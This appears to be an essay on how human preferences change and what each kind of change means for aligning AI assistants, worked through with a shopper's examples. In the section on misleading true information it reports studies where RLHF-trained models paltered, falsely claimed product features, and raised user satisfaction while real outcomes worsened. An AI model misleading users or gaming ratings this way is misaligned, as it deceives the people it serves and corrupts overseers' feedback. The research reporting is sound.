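# How preferences change through learning, experience, reflection and deliberate choice, and what each kind of change implies for AI alignment

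## Preferences and the ways they change

Preference change is a change in which of two options a person would rather have. A child who wants to be a firefighter may grow up to want to be a tax accountant, and most adults can name music or food they no longer like. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) reports that decision theory, the formal study of how people choose and how they should choose, focused for most of its history on agents whose preferences stay the same.

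The omission matters for AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. If an assistant serves someone for ten years, that person's wants will change, sometimes because of the assistant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sorts preference changes by how they come about, and argues that a method that handles one kind of change may not help at all with another.

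### Preference, choice and mood

To have a preference is to want one option more than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". A desire has a single object, so a person can desire both beef chilli and bean chilli and still prefer the beans. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) therefore suggests that we can treat a preference as a comparison between desires. Some preferences cover only one aspect of the options, as when a person prefers beef for its taste but beans for their price. The word "preference" on its own usually means an all-things-considered preference, which the person forms by weighing these aspects together.

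Preferences are easy to confuse with choices. Suppose that Mara, who has bought meat every week for years, stops buying it. Economists in the revealed-preference tradition, which goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, would define her preference by her purchases. On their view, a person prefers X to Y if they never choose Y when X is also available. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this and treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, because people cite preferences to explain what they do, and redescribing behaviour doesn't explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that choices depend on what people think their options will lead to as well as on what they want, so the same choice can come from quite different wants. Anyone who defines Mara's preference by her purchases knows only that she stopped, and has no way to ask whether her wants or her beliefs changed,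 at least until she makes other choices that separate the possibilities.

Passing states such as hunger can also be mistaken for changes in preference. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) distinguishes tastes from "visceral factors", which include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, emotion and drug craving. Hunger is unpleasant in itself, whatever a person ends up eating, whereas whether they would be better off with different tastes is an abstract question. Hunger also comes and goes quickly with circumstances and implies no permanent change in how someone is disposed to behave. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the changes last. Loewenstein adds that visceral states depend on the brain's chemical regulation, while tastes depend on information stored in memory. So if Mara buys a sausage roll on the way home because she is very hungry, she has not gone back to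 preferring meat.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, however, count the effects of hunger and arousal among the ways preferences are "dynamic". Loewenstein himself allows that one could formally treat visceral factors as inputs to taste, and that enjoying a food while hungry probably strengthens the taste for it. The boundary between a passing state and a change in preference is therefore partly a matter of definition. For a system that serves a person over years, lasting dispositions seem better to track, but a system that has only purchase data will have trouble distinguishing a week of unusual hunger from a lasting change in taste.

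### Instrumental preferences, intrinsic preferences and values

Strohmaier and Messerli ask the reader to imagine holding a lottery ticket in each hand. Most people would be indifferent between the two. If they learned that the left-hand ticket was the winner, they would prefer it, but their underlying desire to win would not have changed. The new preference is instrumental, which means it is a preference for something because of what one believes it leads to. An intrinsic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. (Strohmaier and Messerli call these "derived" and "fundamental" preferences.) One way to find someone's intrinsic preferences is to keep asking them to justify what they prefer until they can only answer that they just like one thing more than the other.

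Decision theory has a compact way of writing the distinction. In the version due to Leonard Savage, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, P(*s*) is how probable the person thinks each state is, and U(*a*, *s*) is how much they want the consequence of doing *a* in that state. News about lottery tickets alters P and leaves U alone. If a person stops caring about money, U itself has changed. Both kinds of change can reverse the ranking of two acts, and the reversed ranking does not show which one happened.

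Many preferences depend on values, which are the things a person takes to be worth wanting or caring about, such as health, honesty or kindness to animals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept, because it conveys only that one thing is better than another. Health and honesty are "thick" concepts, because applying them requires knowing a good deal about what they involve. They propose a model of decision-making in which a person rates the options under each relevant value, trades off the ratings as far as the values allow, and then acts. Mara at the shelf might rate beef against beans for health, flavour, cost and the treatment of animals, and her preference results from trading off those ratings. It can change because one of the ratings changes, because she gives a rating more weight, or because she starts to consider another value.

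### What a reward function leaves out

AI researchers usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions numerical scores that an AI system is trained to maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that researchers use these scores to represent too many different things. Some treat reward as the intrinsic desirability of a state, while others treat it as the state's instrumental worth or simply use it to specify a goal. A reward function that scores bean chilli above beef chilli for Mara is the same whether she prefers beans for the sake of her arteries or out of concern for cows.

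The best-known way of learning such a function is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train large language models. People look at pairs of outputs and say which is better. The developers then fit a reward model, R, to these judgments, on the assumption that people tend to pick the output with the higher reward but make mistakes. In the common version, the probability that a person picks A over B is

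P(A over B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))].

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always picking the output that scores higher. Finally, the developers train the AI system to produce outputs that R scores highly. The formula doesn't include time, so if one person picks A over B in January and B over A in June, the best-fitting R gives A and B the same score and treats the disagreement as noise, even if the person changed their mind in March for a good reason.

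*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the static-preference assumption, which is that one unchanging reward function captures what a person wants. In the paper's example, the developers of an imagined therapy chatbot learn a reward model from a user, Charlie, while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and then train the chatbot against that model. The chatbot will keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie was bound to question them later, because its replies are still scored by his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore write the reward function as R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's state of mind. This lets the same action score differently before and after a change in θ, but it doesn't settle which θ should be used to score the action.

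The assumption that preferences are fixed has persisted despite criticism. Kanwal and Tran wrote in January 2026 that most approaches still make it, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) likewise counts a static target among the assumptions built into alignment methods. The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it where a system deals with a user over a short time and the wider social setting can be ignored. They also point out that the people who supply judgments for RLHF mostly answer questions such as how well a reply follows its instructions, rather than reporting their own wants. A standard for good replies may well hold steady while users' wants change. The assumption becomes a problem when an assistant is supposed to help one person across many parts of life for years.

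### Six reasons to stop buying meat

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, preferences change through adaptation, drift, learning, reflection or volition. They set out this list in a few sentences, so this section uses the example of Mara's shopping to fill in some details.

A person may stop wanting meat because she has read that eating a lot of it carries a health risk. This is learning in which a changed belief alters what she finds instrumentally valuable. Or she may spend a month eating other food and find, when she tries meat again, that she no longer enjoys the taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this as learning too, since she has discovered what she finds pleasant, but they say it can alter what a person values intrinsically. The distinction matters because a well-written article can change her preference by informing her of a health risk, but is unlikely to make her stop enjoying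 the taste.

Mara might also have changed without reading or tasting anything new. She might have thought about how she treats her dog, then about pigs, and concluded that her concern for animals was inconsistent. This is reflection, which means reconsidering one's own values and preferences by reasoning, without needing new facts about the world. Or she might have admired a community that does not eat meat and joined it, meaning to make its practice her own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this volition, and give the examples of practising an art form to appreciate it better and adopting a new way of life. Volition starts from what Franklin and colleagues call a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. At the outset, Mara still prefers meat but wants to stop preferring it.

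In the two remaining histories, she does little herself to change her preference. In one, her local shop stopped selling meat and, after a while, she stopped wanting it. This is adaptation, in which preferences adjust to what is available. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences when the options are narrow or unjust. In the other, an advertising campaign used repetition and pleasant pictures until meat no longer appealed to her. This fits best under drift, gradual change that a person neither reasons towards nor chooses, although here the advertisers directed it.

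In all six histories an observer at the till records the same thing.

| Kind of change | Mara's case | What changes | What stays fixed | Can the later preference claim to be better informed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: updated belief | She reads about a health risk | Her belief about what meat does to her, and with it her instrumental preference | Her concern for her health and her other intrinsic preferences | Yes, if the new belief is true |
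| Learning: new experience | She loses the taste for meat after trying other food | Her liking for meat for its own sake | Her beliefs about health, cost and animals | Yes, about what the food is like to eat |
| Reflection | She finds her concern for animals inconsistent | How far she extends that concern, and the preferences that follow from it | The facts she accepts | Perhaps: she has reasoned further, on the same facts |
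| Volition | She joins a community and takes up its practice | What she values, by degrees | Her wish to become that sort of person | No |
| Adaptation | Her shop stops selling meat | Her options, and later what she wants | Her factual beliefs and the arguments she has considered | No |
| Drift | A campaign works on her | How appealing meat seems | Her factual beliefs and the arguments she has considered | No |

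A real case can fall under more than one row. A campaign that told Mara something true about slaughterhouses would belong partly under learning, and one that gave her a good argument would belong partly under reflection. In the week after the shop's meat counter closes, her choices have changed but her preference has not, because she would still buy mince if the counter reopened. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, calls this "pretend" change, in which someone takes on a behaviour under compulsion while their values stay the same. Mara's preference has adapted only when she would no longer buy mince at a reopened counter.

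Ammann also sorts value changes by their result, whereas the table above sorts them by cause. A new value can replace an old one or be added to the existing ones, or an existing value can become more refined. Mara's concern for animals might become more refined because she thought about pigs or because her new friends talked about them every evening, and it is the cause that bears on whether an assistant should simply go along with her.

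It is hard to infer from choices alone why someone's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an empirical study of people's moral preferences over time, reports fundamental deficiencies in choice-based methods for working out how and why people changed. A static reward function treats preferences as fixed, so it cannot represent how or why they change.

### How far informed preferences go

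A natural repair is for an AI system to aim at a person's informed preferences, meaning what they would prefer if they had the relevant facts, instead of what they want today. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. When people are only finding out what they like, we can assume they had a true set of preferences all along without knowing it, and make that the target. When their factual beliefs change, the system can estimate what they would want with better information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the idea might also extend to reflection, if the system could model people as reasoners with limited time and work out what they would come to want after thinking harder.

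The health case shows that the repair works when the earlier and later Mara share a value and differ only in what they know. Both care about her health, so the earlier Mara would agree with the later one if she read the article. The taste case is harder to interpret. If Mara always had a fixed liking for pleasant food, then her preference for meat was instrumental and nothing intrinsic has changed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that experience can alter what people value for its own sake. Reflection raises a different problem, because there is more than one way to resolve an inconsistency. Mara could stop eating pigs, or she could decide that she had been sentimental about dogs. If careful thought could have led her to either conclusion, there may be no single answer to what she would want after thinking harder.

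Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that the repair fails outright for the remaining kinds. They apply the term "genuine value change" to drift, volition and transformation (experiences that change what a person cares about), and they raise the same difficulty for adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases, they write, there is "no sense in which the resulting preferences are more informed" than the earlier ones. If Mara had known every fact on the day she joined the community that she would know five years later, she might still have preferred beef.

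Mara's change does involve some learning, as a defender of informed preferences could point out, because after five years she knows what it is like to live that way. Volition probably never comes without learning. But if she had joined a hunting club, she would have learned what that life is like, and might have come to value it just as sincerely. Knowing what both lives are like may not settle which is better, so an AI system steering her could pick whichever life suited its objective and call the result better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that serving her current preferences is any safer, since a system that does so may have an incentive to change them. They propose aligning the system with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with preferences.

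## Changed beliefs and instrumental preferences

When Mara gives up meat because she has read about a health risk, her preference reverses while everything she cares about stays the same. Savage's expected-utility formula shows how. Suppose that a meat meal is worth 10 to her, a vegetarian meal is worth 6, and an illness caused by eating meat would cost her 100. (One dinner rarely makes anyone ill, so "a meat meal" stands here for a regular diet.) If Mara believes that the chance of illness is *p*, then

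EU(meat) = (1 − *p*) · 10 + *p* · (10 − 100) = 10 − 100*p*

EU(vegetarian) = 6.

At first she believes the risk is 2%, so meat scores 8 and she prefers it. Then a study convinces her the risk is 12%. Meat now scores −2, and she prefers the vegetarian meal, although the figures 10, 6 and 100 have not changed. Her preference switches at 4%, where both meals score 6, so a study that raised her estimate only to 3.5% would have left her eating meat.

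How people react to the same news depends on what they want. Someone who counts the illness as a loss of only 30 would still score meat at 6.4 after reading the study, and could keep eating it without being ignorant or irrational. A new belief also tends to change several preferences together. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that reversing only one preference can break transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a fish pie is worth 7 to Mara, she starts out preferring meat to fish and fish to vegetables. If the study made her prefer vegetables to meat and changed nothing else, her preferences would form a cycle. Under the formula, meat drops below both other meals, so the ranking stays consistent.

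### Restoring the old belief

If a preference changed only because a belief changed, restoring the old belief should restore the old preference. Suppose the journal retracts the study a week later and Mara again believes the risk is 2%. Meat scores 8 again, so she should want it. If she doesn't, something besides her belief about the risk has changed. An assistant can apply this test without a retraction by asking her whether she would go back to meat if the risk turned out to be small, though people can be wrong about what they would do.

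The test is harder to interpret when a habit lasts longer than the belief that started it. Suppose the retraction comes after three years, and Mara accepts it but keeps buying beans. She may just be following her usual route round the shop. If she would say she'd rather have beef when she stopped to think about it, her old preference has returned and she is buying beans out of habit. Or three years of practice may have made her a good vegetarian cook, so a vegetarian meal is now worth 9 to her, while meat scores 8. She may also have lost the taste for meat, which is now worth 5 to her and scores 3. Or she might say she accepts the 2% figure but still feel uneasy about it, in which case she has not fully returned to her old belief.

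So the test shows what supports her preference now, which may differ from what caused it. What supports it now is more useful for an assistant to know. If Mara is buying beans out of habit, a reminder about the retraction is helpful. If her tastes have changed, it would be a mistake for an assistant to put beef back on her shopping list because the study was wrong.

### Serving informed preferences

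The usual proposal for changes of this kind is that an AI system should serve a person's informed preferences. In the formula, the system keeps Mara's utilities and replaces her probabilities with better ones. If she still believes the risk is 2% when the evidence supports 12%, the system treats the vegetarian meal as better for her.

To do this, it has to separate what she believes from what she wants, and it can't do that from her shopping alone. Suppose an assistant has the correct figure of 12% and assumes that Mara knows it too. It sees her buy meat and infers that 10 − 0.12*c* must be more than 6, where *c* is what the illness would cost her. So it concludes that *c* is below about 33, when it is actually 100. The assistant has mistaken her ignorance of the risk for indifference to the illness, and would go on to give her health too little weight in other decisions.

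Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to avoid this mistake when a person is operating a machine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite it as their example of aiming at informed preferences. The idea is that an action that looks clumsy may be sensible given what the person believes the controls do. Reddy and colleagues write these beliefs as T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability the person gives to ending up in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. They assume that the person usually picks the action with the highest expected value Q, with some randomness, where

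Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · [R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γV(*s*′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. R is the immediate reward, V is the value of being in the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, assumes that T matches reality and searches for the R that best explains what the person did. Reddy and colleagues use tasks where R is already known and search for the T that makes the person's actions most probable.

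Once the system has estimated T, it can help with a task without being told the goal. When the person presses a key, the system uses T to work out where they expected to go. It then takes the action that will bring them closest to that result under the real physics.

A single training task is not enough to infer what a person believes about the controls, because if every demonstration aims at the same target, the data fit a person who believes that every key leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues rule this out by using tasks with different targets. They also tried limiting the inferred beliefs to moves that the real controls allow, which helped in some cases.

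They first tested the method on simulated users. One user, navigating a grid of 49 squares, had mixed up the direction keys. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover what this user wanted, but succeeded when given the inferred beliefs. An alternative method that estimated beliefs and goals together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. Another simulated user behaved as if objects had no inertia, and their method recovered that belief too.

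Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. They tended to play as though gravity were weaker than it was, and crashed often. The inferred beliefs matched a slower version of the game, in which the same key presses would have worked better. When the system translated their key presses, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both).

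The study is small, and Reddy and colleagues could not compare the inferred beliefs with what players believed. The system relied partly on data from earlier players while each person played, so it was correcting a misconception that most players shared. The larger obstacle to using the method for Mara is that it needs tasks with known goals. An assistant would have to know how much she cares about flavour and health before it could infer what she believes about meat. Reddy and colleagues found that learning the right beliefs was usually too difficult when the goals were unknown, and observing behaviour is generally not enough to determine both.

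### From controls to conversation

Later researchers have applied the same idea to the feedback that people give during training. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it by video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developers knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could credit the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré treat a person's rating as a sum over features of the behaviour:

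rating = Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present) × (how much they like it).

Given a person's ratings and beliefs, one can solve for their likings and then score each behaviour by the features it really has. But if the person always believes that two features occur together, one cannot tell from their ratings which one they like. The work is theoretical, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a full list of the features people think in.

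People often tell a conversational assistant what they believe, which gives it an advantage over the *Lunar Lander* system. *MindPower* (2025) tests whether models that take in images can spot and correct false beliefs. It reports that open models sometimes did better than people when the beliefs came up in dialogue, but were much weaker when they had to infer the beliefs from visual input.

Even in conversation, systems often take a request at face value. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a programmer who sees an error message about a missing package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already on the machine, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Reinstalling the package would follow the instruction but leave the error in place. They judged about 47% of instructions in real coding sessions to be incomplete or incorrect for the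 task, and found that agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Not all of these instructions came from false beliefs, since an instruction can be incomplete for other reasons.

Ruan and colleagues also built a test of 390 scenarios in which someone's request rests on a mistaken belief. Asking the model GPT-5.6 Sol to infer the person's beliefs and background, and to use them in its answer, raised its average solution score from about 24 to 37. Giving it ten turns of earlier conversation raised the score to about 68. When the researchers gave models the beliefs and background of a different user, average scores fell, so a wrong guess about what someone thinks can be worse than no guess. A language model wrote the scenarios and another graded the answers, although human graders mostly agreed with the grading model. The results suggest that models can often work out a mistaken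 belief when asked, but do so less when someone just gives them a task.

### When Mara asks for something else

Suppose Mara asks her assistant to order beef, still believing that the risk is 2%, and it orders lentils because the evidence supports 12%. On the assistant's estimates, lentils are the better choice for her, but she still has reason to be annoyed, because it could have told her about the study and let her decide. The assistant might also be wrong about how bad the illness would be for her. If she rates the harm of the illness at 30 rather than 100, beef was the better choice by her own standards even at 12%.

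Defenders of informed preferences can reply that the assistant should inform Mara rather than act without telling her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that when a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make the most informed choice possible and stays agnostic about which option is best. If Mara reads the study and changes her order, her request now matches what she would want if informed.

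The *Lunar Lander* system replaced what players asked for, but there was no time to explain gravity to them in mid-descent, and they clearly wanted to land. They also did not seem to feel overruled, since their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Ordering dinner is different because there is time to talk and the goal itself may be in question.

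An assistant that corrected every false belief would be tiresome. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a household robot that stays silent about a false belief until the belief interferes with what the person is trying to do. In its example, David is wrong about where an apple is, and the robot fetches it from the refrigerator only after his mistake has kept him from finding it. By the same standard, if Mara believed that the risk was 2% and it was really 3%, the assistant could leave the error uncorrected, since she would choose meat either way.

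This reply doesn't cover cases where Mara hears about the study and rejects it, or tells the assistant to stop talking about her health. She would want the lentils if she accepted the best evidence, but she still asks for beef. For a meal whose risks fall mainly on her, it seems right to order the beef, because she has had the chance to consider the evidence and the assistant may have misjudged either the risk or what she cares about. But this conclusion depends on respect for her autonomy, since an assistant that aimed only to satisfy her informed preferences would order the lentils.

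### True information that misleads

Informing Mara also raises a problem, because someone has to choose what to tell her. Suppose researchers later find that the 12% figure applies only to people who eat much more meat than she does, and that her own risk is about 3%. Meat then scores 7, again higher than the vegetarian meal. An assistant that mentioned only the 12% study would have told her nothing false but still given her a preference that fuller information would reverse.

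Paltering means misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that describes a fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks. The paper found that RLHF made paltering more frequent and more harmful in two small language models. RLHF also led to plain falsehoods. When one of the models had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. The models seemed to keep track of the truth but stopped reporting it. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants mislead people.

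Some of the same researchers traced the problem to the timing of feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop in which an assistant advised customers who could not see the products' features. When customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The researchers then showed customers a simulated outcome before they rated the advice, such as whether a television had the resolution they had asked for. With this change, satisfaction and real value rose together. They argue that the simulation need not be perfect, because the assistant's advice does not influence the simulation's errors and so training gives the assistant no incentive to exploit them. A language model supplied the ratings in the main experiments, but the method also did better in a study with human participants.

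This is easier to apply to televisions than to diets. A buyer can see the resolution on the first evening, whereas an illness may take decades to appear. A simulation of Mara's health would need a figure for the risk, and whoever chose between 12% and 3% would determine the result. The useful part of the idea is that Mara should be able to judge the assistant's advice by information the assistant did not select.

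She cannot read every paper on nutrition, so the assistant has to be selective. The expected-utility example suggests mentioning whatever would change her choice. By that standard, the assistant should mention the 3% finding, which takes her estimate back below 4%, but could leave out a finding that moved the estimate from 12% to 11%. To apply the standard, however, it has to know at what estimate she would switch, which depends on how much she minds being ill. It is safer to give her an overall estimate, explain what it is based on and mention the main evidence against it. If the 3% finding appears months after the assistant told her about the 12% study, the assistant should raise the subject again, because her current preference is based on what it said.

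### Is there a true preference underneath?

Everything so far assumes that Mara has settled utilities, and that correcting her beliefs will show what she really wants. Economists who study errors in choice often make a similar assumption. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, discusses a dispute about Joe, who is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. The philosopher Daniel Hausman supposes that Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, so his true preference is for fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity, and give these more weight in front of the cake and his waistline more weight in front of a mirror. They argue that calling the preference he has at the mirror his true one would require showing that he reasons badly in the cafeteria, and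 they see no scientific way to show that.

The same thing could happen to Mara without a factual mistake. Suppose she accepts that the risk is 12%. In a doctor's waiting room she might rate the harm of illness at 100, which gives meat a score of −2. At a barbecue with friends she might rate it at 30, so meat scores 6.4 and she prefers it. She has the same information in both places, and more information may not show which weighting is right.

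DesRoches thinks that in some cases there is an answer. If Joe has a stable commitment to his health, which he endorses on reflection and uses to plan what he eats, that commitment identifies what DesRoches calls Joe's values-based preferences. Suppose Joe makes 100 visits, and on each one he would rather have cake that day and fruit on all the others. If he always acts on this preference, he will eat cake 100 times, even though he prefers 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake throughout. He would do better by his own standards if he followed a plan.

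But the plan concerns a pattern of eating, which can include some cake. DesRoches also allows Joe to abandon the commitment if he reconsiders, or to set it aside for a wedding. He accepts that his account covers only people who have such commitments and does not tell policymakers when to intervene. So even an assistant that knew Mara was committed to her health would not know whether tonight's beef was a mistake.

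The critics' case is weakest when a person's only error is a factual one. Even Infante and colleagues accept that when shops sell the same product at different prices, we can assume that buyers want to pay less, including those who choose the more expensive one. Mara's mistake about the risk is the same kind of error if she weighs health against flavour in much the same way wherever she is. If her weighting changes from place to place, the assistant can still correct her beliefs, but it should not claim to have found her true preference.

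Strohmaier and Messerli argue that some changes in what people want do not come from learning more about how to get something they already wanted. They reject the view that only our information ever changes. On that view, Mara could have a fixed true preference, with the waiting room and the barbecue just bringing different facts to her mind.

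## New experience and intrinsic preferences

When Mara loses her taste for meat after a month of eating other food, nothing she has read explains the change. She may have always been disposed to enjoy lentils more than beef, and only discovered this when she first ate them properly cooked. Or she may have become better at cooking and tasting lentils with a month of practice, so she gets more of something she already wanted. The remaining possibility is that eating lentils made her value them for their own sake when she hadn't before, and only in this case has an intrinsic preference changed.

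### Fixed tastes and growing skill

The best-known defence of fixed tastes comes from two economists, Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They suggest that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone, and that apparent changes come from differences in prices, incomes and skills. One of their examples is a person who hears a lot of good music and comes to want more of it. On their account, this person has always wanted "music appreciation", which people produce for themselves out of time and skill. If *M* is the amount of appreciation and *Z* is everything else the person wants, then

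U = U(*M*, *Z*), with *M* = f(*t*, *S*),

where *t* is the time spent on music and *S* is the listener's skill, which Stigler and Becker call a form of "consumption capital". Listening adds to *S*, so later hours produce more appreciation than earlier ones.

Suppose an hour of opera gives a novice 2 units of appreciation and a practised listener 6, each unit is worth 1, and an hour of television is always worth 4. With practice, the listener switches from preferring television to preferring opera, although U has not changed. A novice who knows this has a reason to choose opera at first, as an investment in appreciating it more later. Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the reverse case. Each use makes euphoria harder to produce later, so a user may take more and more heroin for less and less euphoria, while wanting euphoria as much as before.

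They argue that economists who explain behaviour by a change in taste stop looking for causes, whereas those who assume fixed tastes have to keep looking. They don't claim to have proved that tastes are fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli think that intrinsic preferences do change, but they accept part of the argument, agreeing that it is too easy to explain any puzzling behaviour by saying that someone's preferences changed.

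### Do intrinsic preferences ever change?

Strohmaier and Messerli object that we know of physical causes that could change what people want. Heroin acts on the brain, and if preferences are mental states that depend on the brain, it would be surprising if the drug left all the intrinsic ones unchanged. The same goes for brain damage, pregnancy and growing up. Anyone who thinks an adult has the intrinsic preferences they had at age four needs to explain how those preferences stayed the same through so much physical change, but Stigler and Becker don't explain this.

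Keeping tastes fixed also has the drawback of requiring extra assumptions. Stigler and Becker have to suppose that people want euphoria when they take heroin and social distinction when they follow fashion, and then make further assumptions about how demand for these responds to their cost. Strohmaier and Messerli cite the philosopher Richard Bradley, who replies that such assumptions can be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. They also cite Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who argue that explaining every change by new information requires assuming that people have beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of finely described options.

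Someone might instead deny that any preference is intrinsic, because new information could overturn all of them. Bradley points out that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that information can cause a preference to change without giving a reason for the change. In their example, an outgoing person reads a letter about the death of someone they love and loses interest in social events, though they had not wanted company as a means to something that the death made impossible. Meals could similarly teach Mara what lentils taste like and also change what she likes. So even if she learned something, that doesn't show that she had the taste all along.

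These arguments seem strong enough to reject the claim that intrinsic preferences never change. They are less relevant to Mara's case, because eating lentils for a month is very different from using heroin or being bereaved.

### What evidence could tell the accounts apart

If Mara discovered a taste she already had, a few good meals should have revealed it, and the order in which she tried different dishes should not affect what she ends up liking. If she acquired a skill, her enjoyment should rise with an ability we can measure separately, such as telling cumin from coriander. A cooking lesson should make her enjoyment rise faster, and a year without practice should reduce it. To test for a real change in what people value, one could randomly assign people with similar tastes to start with different cuisines, then let them all become thoroughly familiar with every cuisine. If their favourites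 still depended on which cuisine they started with, neither discovery nor skill would explain it well. A defender of fixed tastes could still attribute the difference to some further skill, such as feeling at home with a flavour, but that explanation is untestable unless we can measure the skill separately from the liking.

Experiments on ownership come closer to isolating a change in taste, because participants have little to discover or practise. People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes* (Loewenstein and Adler, 1995) describes this as a change in taste. In one experiment, students who had owned a university mug for only a few minutes wanted $5.96 on average to give it up. Students without one, who chose between a mug and various sums of money, valued it at $4.05.

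But Loewenstein and Adler also mention an unpublished experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Loewenstein, in which new owners became reluctant to trade their object away, though they did not rank it any higher among other objects. So ownership may make people dislike losing a mug without making them like the mug more. The effect of ownership shows that preferences can shift quickly without new facts or skills, but it is weaker evidence that people came to value something new for its own sake.

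### Helping someone who is still finding out

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) how a robot could help a person who is still learning what they like. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") and learns about an arm's reward only by pulling it. The player has to balance trying unfamiliar arms against returning to the best one found so far.

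A small calculation shows why exploring can be worth a bad dinner. Suppose Mara's usual pasta is worth 6 to her. She has never eaten tofu, and there is a 30% chance that it would be worth 9 to her and a 70% chance that it would be worth 3. One tofu dinner is worth 4.8 on average, so if she thinks only about tonight she will order pasta. Over 20 dinners, pasta every night is worth 120. If she tries tofu on the first night and then sticks to whichever dish she prefers, the average is

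0.3 · (20 · 9) + 0.7 · (3 + 19 · 6) = 135.9.

In Chan and colleagues' version, a human and a robot play together. In each round, the human asks for an arm. The robot sees the request and pulls either that arm or another one. The human then sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward, which the robot never observes. The aim is to keep regret low, where

regret = Σ (μ* − μ<sub>*a*(*t*)</sub>).

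Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, μ<sub>*a*(*t*)</sub> is the average reward of the arm the robot pulled in round *t*, and the sum runs over all rounds.

Chan and colleagues' central positive result is that such a robot can help even though it never sees a reward, provided the person asks for the arm with the best average so far more often than for any other. They prove that the robot then has a strategy that makes average regret per round shrink towards zero. The robot tries every arm on a schedule, with the trials becoming rarer but never stopping, and in all other rounds it pulls the arm that the person has requested most often. The person learns from the trials which arm is best, and the robot learns this from the person's requests.

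A robot that assumes people already know their tastes can make things worse. If it always pulls the most requested arm, and the person always asks for whatever has done best so far, the two can settle permanently on an inferior arm. For example, Mara might eat one badly cooked tofu dinner and stop asking for tofu, and the robot would never order it again.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, who had 50 rounds to learn about four arms that each gave a reward of either 0 or 1. A neural network played the robot. When it was trained with the right model of how the person learned, it improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner. One of these, which asked for the best-looking arm nine times out of ten and otherwise picked at random, gained 2.13 in total reward. The same learner did 3.95 worse than with no robot when the robot had been trained on people who already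 knew what they liked. It also did worse than with no robot when the robot had been trained on any of the other kinds of learner, so a robot that expects people to learn but misjudges how they do it can still cause harm.

A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. One simulated person asked for the same arm again if it had just paid and otherwise switched at random. This is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, because they never settle on the best arm. But the robot could tell from each request whether the last arm had paid. With help, this person's regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best strategy achieved without help. Across the strategies tested, the more a person's first five requests revealed about the best arm, the lower the team's regret tended to be (a correlation of −0.82). This suggests that Mara's frank reactions after each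 meal would help an assistant more than a settled weekly order.

The simulated people all followed simple rules, which Chan and colleagues call a significant limitation. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the set-up to people who avoid risk, and let the robot observe the rewards.

### Why the bandit needs tastes that are already there

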